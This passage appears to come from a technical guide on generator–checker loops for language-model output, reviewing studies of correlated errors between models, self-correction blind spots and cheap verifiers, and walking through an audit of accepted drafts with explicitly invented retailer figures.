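In a loop, a checker that solves the task itself and compares answers is like a second programmer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much using different models helps by having twelve models write programs for 224 problems and simulating majority votes. Groups of five programs from at least two models achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model.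 Mixing prompting styles made almost no difference, so giving the same model new instructions is a poor substitute for using a different model. However, the single-model groups were right more often (94% against 91%), presumably because the strongest models supplied more of them. A strong checker can therefore be better than a weak one that makes different mistakes.

### Does a second model find different errors?

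*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on reviewing instead of writing. It used 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Four models (Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) reviewed the artifacts in 900 sessions under ten conditions.

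In the main comparison, each method used two reviews per artifact. Claude in a fresh session plus GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude sessions found 64 (42.7%), a difference of 14 points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). But GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors with one review per artifact, as many as the two Claude sessions together, so the mixed pair's advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82 on the same artifacts, a difference of 4.1 points that is not statistically significant (interval −2.1 to 10.3). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to 58.0%.

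The records behind these numbers have serious problems, most of which Song found in an audit and reported:

- The same-model reviews exist only as transcriptions, without the model's raw output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.
- Fourteen calls to the outside models failed, and Song excluded those too. The results therefore describe reviews that worked.
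- Song chose the pairs after the runs were complete. The three fresh Claude runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs 30.0% to 42.7%.
- A program decided which findings matched the planted errors, and nobody audited it by hand. Naming the right line was enough for a match. The program also compared words with Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, which may have cost Claude some matches.

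When Song recalculated the comparison on an older public dataset, a mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than a same-model pair, a difference that could easily be chance. The study is a reason to try a strong outside reviewer, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from using a different model or a more capable one. Lu and colleagues offer a practical way to choose between candidate reviewers, which is to estimate each one's verifier gain from one round of verdicts on the generator's own drafts.

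### Fresh contexts and hidden reasoning

A fresh context is the easiest change to make, and its value depends on the model. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed 14 models without built-in reasoning the same error in two places. In one version, the error was in the user's message. In the other, it was in the model's own unfinished reply, as if the model had written it. The blind spot is

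1 − (share corrected in its own reply / share corrected in the user's message).

The average blind spot, meaning the relative drop in correction rate when an error is in the model's own reply instead of the user's message, was 64.5%. At that average, a model that corrects 60% of errors in the user's message would correct about 21% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to fix the error but did not use it.

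The effect was much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. They fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had left uncorrected in their own answers when those mistakes appeared in the user's message. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many they could have fixed. The results with planted errors show that the conversation's format matters, but a fresh context would apparently leave most natural errors uncorrected. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so they probably have less to gain from a fresh context.

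Song's results also suggest a small benefit from checking in a fresh session. Claude's F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the conversation that produced the artifact, a difference that could be chance. When Claude checked a second time in the same conversation, its F1 was 21.7%, significantly lower than in the fresh session. All three scores rely on the transcribed records.

A further step is to hide the generator's reasoning, so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't influence the checker. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a partial version, in which the checker has its own conversation history and sees the generator's answer, claims and a paragraph of explanation, but not its internal reasoning. The design alone is not evidence that hiding the reasoning helps. In the medical-image study described earlier, the models' new answers usually fitted the original error even though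 the models could not see that error. For a proof, hiding the argument would also remove what the checker needs to check.

The checker should still see the request, because without it a reviewer can find a contradiction inside a draft but can't tell whether the draft does what the user asked. Song withheld the request from the outside reviewers, and their F1 changed by −0.2 to +3.0 points, but Song didn't test whether those changes were more than chance.

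### What a cheap checker misses

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies systems in which a small model answers every question and a checker sends doubtful answers to a more expensive model. It defines the blind-spot rate as the checker's false acceptance rate on the small model's answers.

When GPT-4o-mini checked answers to mathematics problems, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a generator with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, apparently because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. More wrong answers did not necessarily get through in total, because a better generator also makes fewer mistakes.

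On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 as the checker cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 0.42 to 0.05. In a sample of 200 answers, GPT-4.1 rejected 46%, although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a strong checker cancels the savings from using a small generator. That seems overstated, since even a perfect checker would have rejected 39%. GPT-4.1 rejected about 74 of the 78 wrong answers and 18 of the 122 correct ones, which is a good trade if a wrong answer would do serious harm.

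The researchers also trained a small model on corrections to its rejected answers. During this training, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, compared with about 13% for a copy without the extra training. This was a single training run, and a prompting loop doesn't retrain its generator, so the 32% figure doesn't apply to prompting loops. The gap still matters for any loop because a checker's estimate leaves out the mistakes it accepts.

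Their evidence for using several checkers comes only from a simulation, an artificial sorting task in which each checker accepted everything within its own blind region. With four checkers, any of which could reject an answer, the blind-spot rate fell from 0.76 to 0.40 and the error rate after training fell from 25% to 14%. But the simulation placed the four blind regions independently, and real models tend to share theirs. Checking a random 40% of items and training on the results lowered the error rate only to 22%, because most of those checks covered items the checker could already judge. This result applies to audits used as training data, and a much smaller random sample is still enough to measure the error rate.

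### Auditing the accepted drafts

An audit shows whether the checker accepts more of the generator's mistakes than its earlier test results would predict. It needs two kinds of sample, because accepted drafts alone do not show how often the generator is wrong:

1. Run the checker once on the first draft for each request and keep the verdicts.
2. Draw a random sample of accepted drafts and a smaller one of rejected drafts.
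3. Mix them, remove the verdicts and have someone grade them by an independent route. The grader needs the user's original request, not the constraint list, which may contain a misreading.
4. Estimate how many drafts are both wrong and accepted. These are the joint failures.
5. Compare that number with the product of the generator's error rate and the checker's separately measured false acceptance rate.

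Suppose a retailer runs the loop on 1,000 product notices, and its staff grade 300 of them. These figures are invented:

| First verdict | Notices | Graded | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 700 | 200 | 24 | 84 |
| Rejected | 300 | 100 | 70 | 210 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | | 294 |

The generator's error rate is therefore about 29.4%. Before using the checker, the retailer had tested it on 200 faulty notices from other writers, and it accepted 20 of them, or 10%. If the checker did no worse on this generator's mistakes, the expected number of joint failures would be

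1,000 × 0.294 × 0.10 ≈ 29.

The audit found about 84, nearly three times as many. The 10% false acceptance rate has to come from a separate test, because calculating it from the audit itself gives 84/294, and multiplying that by the error rate would return 84 however well the checker performed.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 95% interval for 24 wrong notices out of 200 runs from 8.2% to 17.2%, or 57 to 121 notices out of 700. If the checker's true false acceptance rate were 14.9%, the top of the interval for 20 out of 200, the expected number would be 44, still below that range. At two minutes per notice, the grading takes ten hours.

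The same comparison shows whether a second checker would add much. Nogueira and colleagues give the expected overlap for two programs that fail on Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests:

expected joint failures = Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T.

For two checkers, T is the number of known errors and each F is the number one checker missed. In Song's main comparison, Claude missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so independence predicts 94 × 86 / 150 ≈ 54 errors missed by both. They both missed 65. The standard deviation in Nogueira and colleagues' formula is

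√[FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1))],

which is 2.9 here. The excess is 3.8 standard deviations, too large to be plausible as chance, if the errors were equally hard to find.

Requests are rarely equally difficult, and uneven difficulty can produce more joint failures than the overall averages predict, even when the generator and checker share no habit. Suppose half of 1,000 requests are easy, with a generator error rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 5%. For the hard half, the rates are 50% and 35%. If the errors are independent within each half, the expected number of joint failures is 2.5 + 87.5 = 90. Multiplying the overall averages, 30% and 20%, gives only 60. The audit should therefore repeat the comparison separately for easy and hard requests. Nogueira and colleagues similarly analyse ordinary and boundary inputs separately.

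The remedy depends on what the wrong accepted drafts have in common. If 15 of the 24 hint at lower energy bills, the constraint is being misread, and a checker from another model family would misread it too. The retailer can reword the constraint and add those notices to the checker's tests. Had the checker caught those 15, the estimate would have been about 32 joint failures, close to the expected 29. If the drafts contain invented facts, the checker needs a source to compare them with. If they contain varied mistakes that a different model catches, replacing the checker is worth the money. If the excess of joint failures over the expected number disappears within each level of difficulty, the retailer can send the hard requests to a person.

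The loop can be unsafe even when the result is close to the product. With 29 joint failures, about 4% of the accepted notices would still be wrong. If that is too many, the retailer needs a more accurate checker or generator, because greater independence would not help.

The audit covers only first drafts, so the retailer should also grade a random sample of the notices it publishes. Revision and repeated checking can let through mistakes that the first verdict caught. After any change to the constraints, the checker or either model, the retailer has to grade new samples of both first drafts and published notices.
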